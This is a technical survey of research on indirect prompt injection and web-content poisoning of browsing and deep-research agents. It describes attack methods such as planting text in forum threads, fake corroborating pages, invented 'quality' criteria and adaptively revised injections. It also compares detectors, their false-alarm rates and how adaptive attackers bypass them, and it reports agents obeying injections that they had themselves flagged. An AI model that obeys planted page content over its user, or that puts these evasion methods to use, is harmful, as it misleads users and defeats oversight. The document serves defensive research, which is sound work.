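| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 81.4 | 28.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 78.8 | 86.0 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0 | 93.6 | 98.0 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9 | 95.0 | 96.9 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 95.4 | 97.0 | 91.4 |

An agent's resistance to the original injections poorly predicts its resistance to the revised ones. GPT-5.5 resisted the originals better than Sonnet 5 did, but the revised injections succeeded against it more than twice as often as against Sonnet 5. Kimi K2 had one of the lowest attack success rates on the originals and the highest on the revised injections. The program eventually succeeded against all seven agents on 284 of the tasks.

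Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were much better at refusing a harmful action than at keeping an attacker's content out of their answers. This may be because changing files or messages takes at least one tool call and often several, which gives the model more chances to stop, as GPT-4o did in the MUZZLE runs. Developers may also have trained their models harder against harmful actions than against misleading answers. Chen and colleagues do not test either explanation. The gap is small for the weaker agents. The overall rates imply that roughly 70% of the goals were to change the answer, so a test with a larger share of harmful actions would have made Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 look considerably safer.

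### Developers' own figures

Developers report much lower rates. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it called prompt injection "far from a solved problem". Its system card for the later Claude Opus 5 reports large gains in resistance across coding, computer use and browser use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. It also cites a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a more recent Anthropic system card, notes a further improvement against indirect injection.

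Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a good result, but by the usual statistical rule the true success rate could be as high as about 2% on scenarios of the same kind. The result also depends on how strong the testers' attacks were.

OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 models against attacks, some of them written by GPT-Red, a model it trained to find injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks succeeded more often, at 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

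### Why the rates are not comparable

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol (3.77%) and Claude Sonnet 5 (30.7%) measure different things, so they don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is about eight times as safe. OpenAI's figure is the share of single attempts that succeed. The Sonnet 5 figure is the share of tasks on which at least one of up to 64 attempts succeeds, with each attempt building on the failures before it.

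The formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for k attempts with a chance p each, does not reliably convert a single-attempt success rate into a rate for repeated attempts. VentureBeat reports that, without extra safeguards, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. The formula predicts a 79% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6% after 200. The likely reason is that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. With extra safeguards, the measured rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

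Success rates also depend on the unit that researchers count. In LoginTrap, the attack on the agent running GPT-4o failed on a fair number of individual tasks, but when the team gave each page nine attempts, spread over three tasks, all 80 pages produced at least one leak. In MUZZLE's best-known result, injections succeeded in 86.7% of runs, compared with 20% for a fixed template from an earlier benchmark, but Syros and colleagues chose goals for which they had already confirmed a working attack. The 86.7% therefore measures how reliably a successful injection works when reused, and excludes the goals for which MUZZLE never found one.

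An attacker who plants an injection on a public page writes the text once, and every agent that opens the page is a new attempt. Even if the injection works on only 0.5% of visits, about 50 users lose their data when 10,000 agents read the page. The attacker can also test versions on their own copy of the product, as MUZZLE's design assumes, and publish only the one that worked.

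## How planted content changes a research report

The planted comment on page 23 of the water filter run can influence the report without containing a command, because the user has already told the agent to read pages and draw a conclusion from them. If the agent accepts the comment as true, it is still doing what the user asked. It can't ignore all comments from owners, because an honest account of a filter after a year of use is useful.

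*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a research agent's work into four stages: retrieval, planning, weighing evidence and writing. Planted content can act at each stage. To affect the report, the comment on page 23 first has to turn up in a search, and it may then prompt the agent to look up the brand. The agent also has to accept the comment after comparing it with other pages, and include it in the final text.

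### Pages the agent keeps finding

A research agent writes its own search queries, so an attacker who publishes a new page can't know which queries it needs to rank for. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes an attack, WARP, that avoids this problem by adding a short text to a page that agents already find often and that anyone can contribute to, such as a Reddit thread. In the paper's tests, sites with user-generated content supplied 17% to 23% of the pages that three open-source research agents retrieved.

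To find good targets, the team measures how often a page recurs across related questions:

ρ(u; Q) = (1/|Q|) × Σ 1[u ∈ R(q)], summed over every question q in Q

Here Q is the set of questions, R(q) is the set of pages the agent retrieves for question q, and 1[…] equals 1 if page u is in that set and 0 otherwise. Suppose five people ask about water filters in different words. If a forum thread turns up in four of the five runs, its recurrence is 0.8, while a manufacturer's page that turns up once has a recurrence of 0.2. A comment planted in the forum thread would reach four of the five users, even if the attacker had seen none of their questions. Recurrence measures only reach, since an agent can retrieve a page without using it.

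The team ran 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. The agents were STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all running on GPT-4o-mini. For each agent and topic, the team chose the user-edited page that had come up most often in runs without planted text. Whenever that page came up again, their software added about 13 words promoting something that does not exist, such as an invented restaurant. Only the agent's copy of the page changed, so nothing false went onto the live web.

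| Agent | Runs that retrieved the page | Reports that cited it | Reports that named the invented item | Reports that named it, among runs that retrieved the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38% to 51% of reports cited the planted text. In the detailed results, that range appears in the last column, which excludes runs that never retrieved the page. Across all runs, 34% to 61% of reports cited the page and 22% to 37% named the invented item.

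The agents received only the excerpt of about 25 words that accompanies a search result, so the planted words made up roughly a third of what they read from that page. The attack also worked when the agents read whole Reddit threads. The team added about 130 words to the end of three threads per topic, and 30% to 53% of the reports from exposed runs named the item. OmniThink resisted best in both tests, probably because it passes on only the passages most similar to the section it is writing.

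The results also varied by topic. Among exposed runs, an invented roadside assistance service appeared in 67% of Co-STORM's reports and all of STORM's, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in 30% of Co-STORM's and none of STORM's. The team had picked topics that people discuss a lot online, so the retrieval rates are probably higher than for research questions in general. After a draft of the study became public, moderators of a forum on medical supplements said they were already seeing similar attempts. The team then ran 460 supplement questions through Co-STORM, and a nonexistent compound appeared in 10% of the reports.

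Zhang and colleagues also tested defences, including blocking eight large sites that host user content. This stops the attack on those sites. On Co-STORM, it lowered the team's average quality score only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but they doubt that the score captures the loss of first-hand experience. A fixed list of sites will also miss smaller forums.

Filtering by perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, did worse. It can catch the garbled text that some older attacks produce, but the planted sentences here were more fluent than ordinary comments, so the filter would remove genuine comments first. Comparing finished reports did not help either. The attack changed only a few sentences, so an attacked report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on one topic were to each other. The team estimated that having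 a model screen every user-written passage would increase model calls by 7% to 11%, but did not test how many planted passages it would catch.

### Steering later searches

What an agent reads early affects what it searches for next. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) exploit this in *FORGE*, an attack on the planning stage. They tested it mainly on gpt-researcher, an open-source agent that runs a first search, uses the results to list subtasks and then searches for each one. The attacker plants up to five documents, each arguing for one step of a false story, so that together they look like several sources reaching the same conclusion.

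In one example, the user asked about the current state of commercial nuclear fusion. The planted documents claimed that the mainstream approach had failed and that sonofusion, which would use sound to drive fusion, had taken over. The agent added a subtask on sonofusion, and its searches for that subtask were likely to return more of the planted documents.

To measure the damage, the team takes 30 claims from each report and checks which of them match the planted story. Their score, PRISM, is the total weight of the matching claims divided by the total weight of all 30. Plain factual claims have a weight of 4, and claims that frame the whole topic have a weight of 8. The team chose these weights themselves, but they report similar trends with other weights.

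A further experiment separated the effect of the plan from that of the evidence. The team saved the subtask lists from runs with one planted document and runs with five, then reused each list while changing how many planted documents the later searches could find.

| Subtask list taken from | One planted document in later searches | Five planted documents in later searches |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
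| Runs with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the first list, four extra planted documents did not change the PRISM score, presumably because the agent rarely ran searches that would return them. Changing the list raised the score even when the later searches could find only one planted document.

The team's defence, root query anchoring, repeats the user's original question to the model whenever it proposes new subtasks or draws findings from what it has read. On ten questions, it cut the PRISM score from 38.5% to 18.3%. Three other defences left scores of 24% to 29%. The score is a weighted share of the claims in a report, not the share of runs in which the attack succeeded. Report quality also rose from 0.50 to 0.62, perhaps because the reports stayed closer to the question. The test was small, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write documents that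 stay close to the user's question.

### Pages that seem to agree

An attacker can fake independent support for a claim, which is a sensible thing to look for when pages disagree. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called HAE-GEO that tests how well agents cope with planted evidence. It mixes 770 planted pages about 154 invented brands (five pages per brand) into 72,039 real ones. The brands cover everyday products and services, such as sunscreen and power banks. The false claim about each brand stays the same across three increasingly elaborate levels of presentation: a bare claim, the claim inside a plausible guide or review, and the claim backed by ratings, test reports and certificates on pages that seem independent.

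Ten agents answered 120 questions in Chinese at each level. Each agent ran once with a standard prompt and once with a warning to be careful with unfamiliar brands and check claims against independent sources. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent recommended an invented brand, even weakly, counting only runs in which it had come across one.

| Agent's model | Bare claim | Apparent agreement | Bare claim, with warning | Apparent agreement, with warning |
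|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7 | 51.6 | 17.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3 | 46.8 | 33.3 | 42.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5 | 35.9 | 10.9 | 18.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4 | 65.1 | 54.7 | 46.8 |
| Mean of all ten | 43.4 | 51.0 | 28.6 | 38.8 |

Apparent agreement made most agents easier to fool, but it had a larger effect on whether they noticed that the evidence was unreliable. A judge model scored how well each agent recognised this, from 0 to 2. With the standard prompt, the average score fell from 1.02 for bare claims to 0.33 for apparent agreement. The warning helped Kimi K3 a great deal and GPT-5.6 Sol hardly at all. It also raised token use by about a quarter on average and made the answers slightly less useful.

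The warning raised the share of exposed runs with a successful check from about 2% to 17%, and the share was almost the same at all three levels. A check counted only if the agent searched for independent evidence about the brand and then read a new page that was not planted. An invented brand has few or no such pages, so the 17% probably understates how often agents tried to check.

In Bi and colleagues' tests with the warning, agents accepted an invented brand and afterwards found independent evidence in only 23 runs, and they dropped the brand in 17 of those. This suggests that agents usually corrected themselves when they found such evidence but seldom found it, whereas Bi and colleagues conclude that checking rarely leads to a correction. With the warning, turning on explicit reasoning also cut the rate for Qwen3.8-27B from 43.3% to 23.5%.

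A single page may be enough for an attack to succeed. Luo and colleagues describe SafeSearch, a test that adds one unreliable website to real search results in 300 cases. The highest attack success rate was 90.5%, and misinformation that is hard to verify was the most dangerous.

### Inventing a new criterion

An attacker can also change the basis for comparing products without altering the facts about rival products. Luo and colleagues call this agenda seeding. The attacker invents a measure of quality, presents it as important but overlooked, and publishes results in which their own product does best. For portable power stations, the invented measure was a "Transient Load Stability Index". The attacker does not claim on any of the pages that the product is the best overall.

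The team tested the idea offline in 20 product categories, each with five invented products. They fixed every product's scores on four ordinary criteria, so that each category had a right answer and the attacker's product was third best. In runs without the attacker's pages, the agents chose the right product every time. The attacker then added three pages of a single kind: promotional pages calling the product the best, the same pages with a sentence telling AI assistants to rank it first, or agenda-seeding pages. Some runs had 18 ordinary pages on the category, and others had only six, to imitate a topic that few people write about. Including all the variations and defence tests, the experiment had 3,520 runs.

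| Attack | Attacker's product ranked first, 18 ordinary pages | Attacker's product ranked first, 6 ordinary pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Promotion | 0% | 6% |
| Promotion with a command | 5% | 1% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 28% |

The agents read the promotional pages in every run and nearly always cited them, but other pages contradicted them. No honest page mentioned the invented measure, so none contradicted it. Agents then searched for it by name in 72% of runs with 18 ordinary pages and 88% of runs with six, and at least 96% of the reports mentioned it.

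The extra searches were not always necessary. With six ordinary pages, the agent found the attacker's results for the measure in the first round in 82% of runs, before it had planned any follow-up. Planning seems to make the attack stronger, but the essential step is getting the new criterion into the evidence.

The three models in the test varied widely. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash mentioned the invented measure in every report, but ranked the attacker's product first in only 2.5% of runs with 18 ordinary pages and 7.5% with six. Qwen3.8-Flash ranked it first in 22.5% and 47.5% of runs, respectively. A report can repeat planted content without relying on it, so counting mentions or citations sometimes overstates the harm.

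The command almost always failed, but it was one fixed sentence that the team did not revise after each failure. In tests by Chen and colleagues, such revision made injections far more successful. The experiment therefore shows only that agenda seeding works better than a simple command.

Luo and colleagues tested several defences on two of the models, for which agenda seeding had put the attacker's product first in 20% of runs overall. A detector that looks for commands removed every page containing one but flagged none of the agenda-seeding pages. A filter that dropped follow-up searches too far from the original question reduced searches for the invented measure, but the attacker's product still came first in 20% of runs. They present this filter as a version of root query anchoring, the FORGE defence. However, FORGE reminds the model of the question instead of blocking searches, so this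 result doesn't show that it would fail. It might well struggle, though, because a measure of how well power stations perform is relevant to a question about which one to buy.

Telling the agent to cross-check its sources worked better, cutting the rate to 8.8%. But it also lowered the share of clean runs in which the agent chose the right product from 100% to 86%, mostly because the agent more often declined to choose. Provenance tagging, the team's own defence, did not lower that share, but it only cut the rate to 15%.

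These rates don't carry over to the real web. One model wrote all the ordinary pages, the search engine was simple, and each category had far fewer pages than a real product would. The models also ran with their thinking mode off. They might do better with it on, since explicit reasoning made agents harder to fool in HAE-GEO.

### What reaches the final report

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested whether false conclusions in an agent's sources reach its finished report. For each of 100 research tasks, they wrote a false conclusion and generated documents that supported it, styled as papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts. They gave these documents to two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. They counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

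Without planted documents, no report was misled. A single planted document misled 54.7% of reports on average. Adding more documents raised the average only slightly, to a peak of 61.0% with three. Style mattered more. Documents that looked like research papers misled 61.0% of reports, compared with 37.5% for those that looked like social media posts. A document's place in the search results made almost no difference.

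Timing had the largest effect. Planted documents misled 40.5% of reports when the agent received them before it began its research, 44.2% when they arrived midway, and 85.5% when they arrived just before it wrote the report. An agent that receives a document late has little chance to find anything that contradicts it. Documents supplied at the start misled WebThinker much less often than DeerFlow (28% and 53%), but those supplied at the end misled both at similar rates (88% and 83%). WebThinker breaks the question into smaller parts and condenses what it reads, which may remove some of the false material that arrives early, but doesn't protect it from false material that arrives just before it writes.

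In *FORGE*, by contrast, early documents did the damage, probably because they lead the agent towards more of the attacker's pages, and an early start lets those pages build on one another. Zhu and colleagues' documents were not designed to steer later searches, so further research was more likely to turn up genuine pages that weakened their effect. An attacker usually can't choose when an agent will read a page, however.

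Further rounds of research can also make planted material harder to recognise. When Pan and colleagues varied the number of rounds, the overall PRISM score stayed between 13% and 16%, but the form of the planted story changed. In a shallow report on industrial policy, it appeared as a perspective on the topic. In a deeper one, it appeared as factual statements about mechanisms and measurements, which a reader might accept even if they would question a slanted interpretation.

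Zhu and colleagues kept a false document only if five models with access to search had each judged it misleading. Those five included the three models that later ran the agents, so each of the three could recognise the false documents when checking them was its whole task. The same models often accepted a false document when it was one of many sources in a long research task.

This suggests adding a separate checking step, and the team tried two on DeerFlow. One told the agent to verify important claims as it worked, and the other had a second agent check the finished report claim by claim. Without either check, DeerFlow was misled in 60% to 76% of its reports, depending on the model. With both, the range was 15% to 62%. The weakest model did slightly worse with both checks than with either one alone. The second agent searched the same pages, including the planted documents, so it could be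 misled in the same way as the first agent.

### Tests on commercial products

Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of research and search agents. None planted content on the web and followed it into the reports of a commercial deep research product. Such a test would put false information in front of real users, and outside researchers cannot intercept the pages that the product's servers fetch.

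Zhang and colleagues could therefore only examine which sources the commercial products cite. On their 176 questions, 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations were to user-content sites, compared with 3 of 748 for OpenAI Deep Research. This makes Gemini look more exposed to WARP, but a product may read many pages that it never cites.

Zhu and colleagues gave Gemini Deep Research false documents as local sources and left its normal web search on. One document misled 27% of reports, and three misled 54%. The rate was only 8% when the documents came from institutions with little apparent authority. An agent may give more weight to a file from its user than to a page it finds itself, so these figures do not predict how often a planted web page would mislead a report.

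One demonstration did use the live web, but it was journalism and it tested chatbots. In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation in China invented a fitness tracker called the Apollo-9 and published fake reviews, rankings and user testimonials for it. According to Bi and colleagues, several chatbots then listed the Apollo-9 among their top choices when asked to recommend a health bracelet.

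## Detecting injected text

Some detectors examine a page before the agent receives it. Others run after the agent has chosen its next action and check whether something on a page caused that action. If a detector flags something, the harness can drop the page, stop the run or record a warning for a person to check.

### Patterns, classifiers and judges

The simplest detectors compare page text with a list of patterns, such as common phrases for overriding instructions, and flag any page with a match. Chen and colleagues used 25 such patterns, alongside a classifier, to find candidate pages for *BrowseSafe++*. Pattern matching takes very little computation, and a person can see which words triggered a match. But it flags articles that quote those words, and an attacker can avoid it by rewording the injected text.

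A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. In one design, a language model turns the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small statistical model converts those numbers into a score. In another, developers train a language model further to produce the score directly. PromptGuard 2, which the original *BrowseSafe* paper describes, works this way and has only 22 to 86 million parameters. In both designs, the classifier flags the text if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but flags more harmless pages.

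Classifiers are fast, but they may learn only the attacks they were trained on. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 detectors on six published attacks against web agents. They trained one simple classifier on injected posts from a forum and a code-hosting site. It caught 90% of new posts from the same attack but nothing from any other attack.

A developer can also give the page to a general-purpose language model and ask whether it contains a malicious instruction. The model answers yes or no, sometimes with a reason. This method needs no training, and a capable model can recognise wording that no list contains. *WAInjectBench* tested one such judge, PromptArmor, running on GPT-4o. It wrongly flagged about 0.1% of harmless passages and caught 61% of the injected posts. The researchers then rewrote the posts by hand, keeping the aim but removing the explicit instructions,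 and the share caught fell from 70% to 36%. The 61% and 70% figures are for the same attack, so the results are somewhat noisy, but the drop is much larger than the gap between them.

### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test uses a model's weakness for injected text to find that text. The harness generates a random string, the secret key, and tells a separate detection model to repeat the key and ignore whatever follows. It then attaches the page text. If the key is missing from the reply, the model has probably obeyed something on the page, so the harness flags the page. In symbols, it flags page x if

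k ∉ g(s ‖ x)

where g is the detection model, s is the instruction containing the key k, and ‖ means that one text follows the other.

A detection model that is good at ignoring injected text will return the key, so the attacked page will pass the test. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains the detection model to be easier to hijack. The training alternates between two steps. First, a simulated attacker adjusts the injected text so that the detection model still returns the key while the application's own model carries out the attacker's task. The detection model is then trained to omit the key on those texts but still return it on clean ones. Each side trains against the other's latest version, which makes this a minimax problem.

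In tests on seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarising, *DataSentinel* wrongly flagged almost no clean texts and missed at most 7% of attacks. The ordinary known-answer test wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean texts on some tasks and missed up to 21% of the stronger attacks. *DataSentinel* did worse when the attacker's task was the same as the user's. If the user wants to know whether a message is spam, for example, the attacker can mislead the model by altering the data, without adding an instruction.

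### Re-running the agent without the user's task

An agent that obeys an injection is following instructions on the page, so it should take much the same actions even without the user's request. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to detect injections.

At each step, the agent's model proposes its tool calls as usual, but the harness holds them back. The harness then runs the model a second time, giving it everything the tools have returned so far. In place of the user's request, this second run gets a neutral one, to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. The harness keeps a list of all the tool calls that the second run proposes. It compares each call c from the real run with every call h on the list, and raises an alert if

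sim(c, h) > θ

It measures similarity by describing each call in words, converting the descriptions to vectors and taking the cosine of the angle between them. The team set the threshold θ at 0.8. The list includes calls from earlier steps because the second run has no user task to do first and may reach the attacker's instruction sooner.

In the water filter case, the second run would not have the user's address, which was in the request, but it might still try to submit a form to the same outside site. *MELON* ignores some details of a call, such as the body of an email, so the calls from the two runs could still match.

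The team tested *MELON* on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, the average attack success rate fell from 16.1% to 0.2%. *MELON* roughly doubles the number of model calls, and when there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 80% to 68%. It also raised false alarms on 9 of the 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. The team argues that these are real security risks rather than errors, but the user's task would still be left unfinished.

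Checking actions instead of pages can avoid stopping runs unnecessarily. A judge that screens pages stops the run whenever it finds an injection, even one the agent would have ignored. In the same tests under attack, agents completed 59% of the users' tasks with *MELON* and 21% with GPT-4o as a judge.

*MELON* compares only tool calls. Of the 66 missed attacks examined in the paper, 73% achieved their aim through the agent's text, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. This is a serious gap for research agents, whose main product is text.

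### Readings of the model's internal activity

Detectors can also use a model's internal activity as it processes a page. Ye and colleagues trained a classifier to study role confusion, which uses this activity to estimate the probability that the model represents a passage as the user's words. In their experiments, attacks succeeded more often when this probability was high for text from a web page, so a high value could serve as a warning sign. They used the classifier to explain attacks rather than to screen pages, so their work doesn't show how many harmless pages it would flag.

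Attention tracking is a related method. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier token, and a shift from the user's instruction to a passage on the page suggests that the model is following the passage instead. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which the company running the model has but a developer who pays to use it over the internet normally doesn't. *MELON* leaves attention tracking out of its comparison for this reason.

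### Tests on web attacks

The table gives the percentage of injected passages that each text detector caught in *WAInjectBench*. The training data for the trained detectors contained general prompt injections, not attacks on web agents.

| Detector | Form text with instructions | Forum and code-hosting posts | Pop-up text | Form text without instructions | Image captions without instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
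| PromptArmor (judge) | 92 | 61 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 100 | 0 | Under 1 | 0 | 8 |
| DataSentinel | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary known-answer test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag from any text detector | 100 | 61 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

The pop-ups did contain instructions, but the surrounding text seems to have obscured them. GPT-4o caught 75% of the same pop-ups from screenshots, where a box covering the page is easy to see. It caught none of the attacks that make tiny changes to a page's pixels. The detection models in this study are old, and current ones would probably do better on the first three columns.

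Combining detectors increases false alarms. The false-positive rate of the combination was nearly the sum of the individual rates, because the detectors made mistakes on different passages. For forum and code-hosting posts, it was 2.5% per passage. A page in that set had 6.7 passages on average, so if errors are independent, the share of harmless pages with at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.717 ≈ 15.5%

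A low false-positive rate per passage can therefore mean a high one per page.

### How BrowseSafe-Guard learns from paired pages

BrowseSafe-Guard is a pair of classifiers that Chen and colleagues trained on *BrowseSafe++*. One takes text (HTML, Markdown or an accessibility tree) and the other takes screenshots. Both start from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model.

Ordinary web pages are full of instructions, such as button labels, cookie notices and help text, and a detector has to tell these apart from injections. If a developer takes attacked pages from one set of sites and harmless pages from another, the detector can score well by learning the difference in topic or layout. Each attacked page in *BrowseSafe++* has a clean copy that is identical except for the injection, so the detector can't use topic or layout to tell them apart. *BrowseSafe++* uses 29,500 pairs for training and 9,175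 for testing. During training, the text detector receives the part of the page around the injection and the matching part of the clean copy.

For an attacked page x⁺ and its clean copy x⁻, training minimises

L(x⁺, x⁻) = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

Here f(x) is the detector's raw score, and a higher score means an injection is more likely. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the score moves toward the wrong answer. For the attacked page, it equals ln(1 + e^(−f)), which is close to zero when the score is high and grows as the score falls. For the clean copy, it equals ln(1 + e^f), which is close to zero when the score is low and grows as the score rises. These two terms train the detector to score each page on its own, as it must in normal use.

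The last term compares the two pages. Softplus(z) is ln(1 + e^z), which is close to zero when z is well below zero and close to z when z is well above it. The term therefore stays small only if the attacked page scores clearly higher than its clean copy. The margin m sets how much higher, and λ sets the term's weight. For the text detector, m is 0.5 and λ is 0.75.

If an attacked page with a cookie notice scores 2 and its clean copy scores −1, the loss is about 0.28. If the clean copy also scores 2, because the detector is reacting to the cookie notice, the loss rises to about 1.86, including 0.73 from the last term. Chen and colleagues do not report a version trained without this term, so its effect on the results is unclear.

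In use, the text detector splits a page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, scores each one and takes the highest score as the page's score. An injection at the bottom of a long page therefore counts as much as one at the top. The screenshot detector works similarly, using a small image of the whole page and overlapping full-width tiles. The team set a separate threshold for each page view, using pairs held back from the training data.

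### Scores in each page view

*BrowseSafe++* ranks detectors by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged pages that really contain an injection:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector in the earlier water filter example flagged three pages, including one of the two attacked ones. Its precision was 1/3 and its recall 1/2, so its F1 was 0.4, or 40 on the 0–100 scale that Chen and colleagues use. The table gives F1 and then the false-positive rate. The general-purpose models were used as judges, with a published detection prompt.

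| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 / 1.35% | 93.26 / 7.40% | 92.98 / 5.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 / 14.32% | 91.30 / 15.10% | 91.55 / 13.82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, answered pages only | 90.44 / 6.53% | 88.64 / 8.46% | 88.47 / 8.77% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, refusals counted as flags | 86.56 / 23.57% | 87.17 / 20.41% | 85.88 / 23.88% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 / 4.03% | 84.89 / 3.77% | 84.44 / 4.84% |

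Detectors with similar F1 scores can make different mistakes. On HTML, the published figures imply that GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of attacked pages, close to BrowseSafe-Guard's 98%, but wrongly flagged one harmless page in seven. Opus 5.5 flagged few harmless pages but caught only about 80% of attacked ones. Fable 5.1 has two rows because it refused to classify 25% to 30% of pages. On HTML, it refused 42% of attacked pages and 18% of clean ones, so a refusal is an unreliable sign of an attack.

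BrowseSafe-Guard is also cheap, at about $0.18 per 1,000 pages. The frontier models cost between $19 and $181.

The comparison favours BrowseSafe-Guard in one respect, since it trained on pages from the same collection as the test, while the general-purpose models had only a prompt. The test also contains only injections that a panel of language models had already recognised, and half of its pages are attacked, a far higher share than an agent would normally encounter. The published scores do not come from a stricter test that trains the detector on earlier injections and scores it on later ones, although this would be possible because every real injection in the collection has a date.

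BrowseSafe-Guard scores about five points higher on HTML than on the other text views, while the three frontier models in the table vary by about two points or less across views. HTML may give a trained detector more evidence that a passage is out of place. It may also preserve traces of how the team inserted each injection into a rewritten page, and those traces would not exist on a real site.

The page view also affects which attacks a detector catches. Moving to Markdown lowered recall by 14 to 16 points for three types of attack, including role manipulation, but by only 4 points for explicit demands to ignore earlier instructions. Checking several views can catch more attacks. The small open model gpt-oss-20b caught 74% of attacks in its best single view and 88% when a flag in any of the three text views counted as a detection. Combining the views this way would also combine their false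 alarms.

Screenshots are harder for most models. BrowseSafe-Guard reached an F1 of 93.32 on them, with a false-positive rate of 6.08%. The best of the four general-purpose models in this test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 78.70 and flagged 28% of harmless pages. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 fell from 78.43 on accessibility trees to 37.53 on screenshots. The team did not run the larger frontier models on screenshots.

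### Models that flag an injection and still follow it

Chen and colleagues also had 15 models classify attacked pages and, in a separate test, carry out a user's task on the same pages. The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of these (74.15%) the same model had flagged the page in the classification test.

Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, Opus 5.5 on 15.8%, Fable 5.1 on 12.7%, GPT-5.5 on 2.0% and GPT-6 Astra on 1.6%.

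The rates for the three Claude models are much higher than the success rates for unrevised injections, which were between 0.5% and 4%. One likely reason is that the two tests measured success differently. In this test, the judge counted any movement towards the injected instruction, such as adopting a tone that only the injection specified. The task prompt also included an instruction to finish every step without stopping for confirmation, which probably made models more compliant.

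The 74% figure shows that, during a task, models often fail to use their ability to recognise injections. It does not show that recognising an injection makes a model more likely to follow it, because a model that can recognise most injections will recognise most of the ones it follows, even if recognising and following are unrelated.

Chen and colleagues do not test why. One likely reason is that the classification prompt asks directly about an attack, while the task prompt asks only for a finished job, so the model has to consider the possibility of an attack unprompted. Models showed a similar weakness with false documents: they could identify them when checking was the whole task, but often accepted them during long research. How a model represents who is speaking may also matter, because an agent that represents the passage as the user's words has a reason to obey it, while a classifier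 only has to label it.

A separate check before the agent reads the page could therefore help, even if the same model does both jobs. It requires an extra model call for every page, and the agent loses any harmless pages that the check flags.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Most developers test a defence on a fixed set of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could keep revising their text. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but most failed more than 90% of the time against these attackers.

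| Defence | Type | Result against adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters | Over 90% success against each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% success |
| DataSentinel | Known-answer test | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Re-run without the user's task | 76% success, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Changes to the prompt | Over 95% success against each |
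| StruQ | Model trained to resist injection | Bypassed in every case |
| MetaSecAlign | Model trained to resist injection | 96% success |

The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly for jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. They failed at similar rates.

These attackers had large computing budgets, and those attacking the filters could see each detector's confidence score. Someone posting a comment on a forum usually has neither advantage, although they could download an open detector and practise on their own computer. In a contest with over 500 participants, human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected subset.

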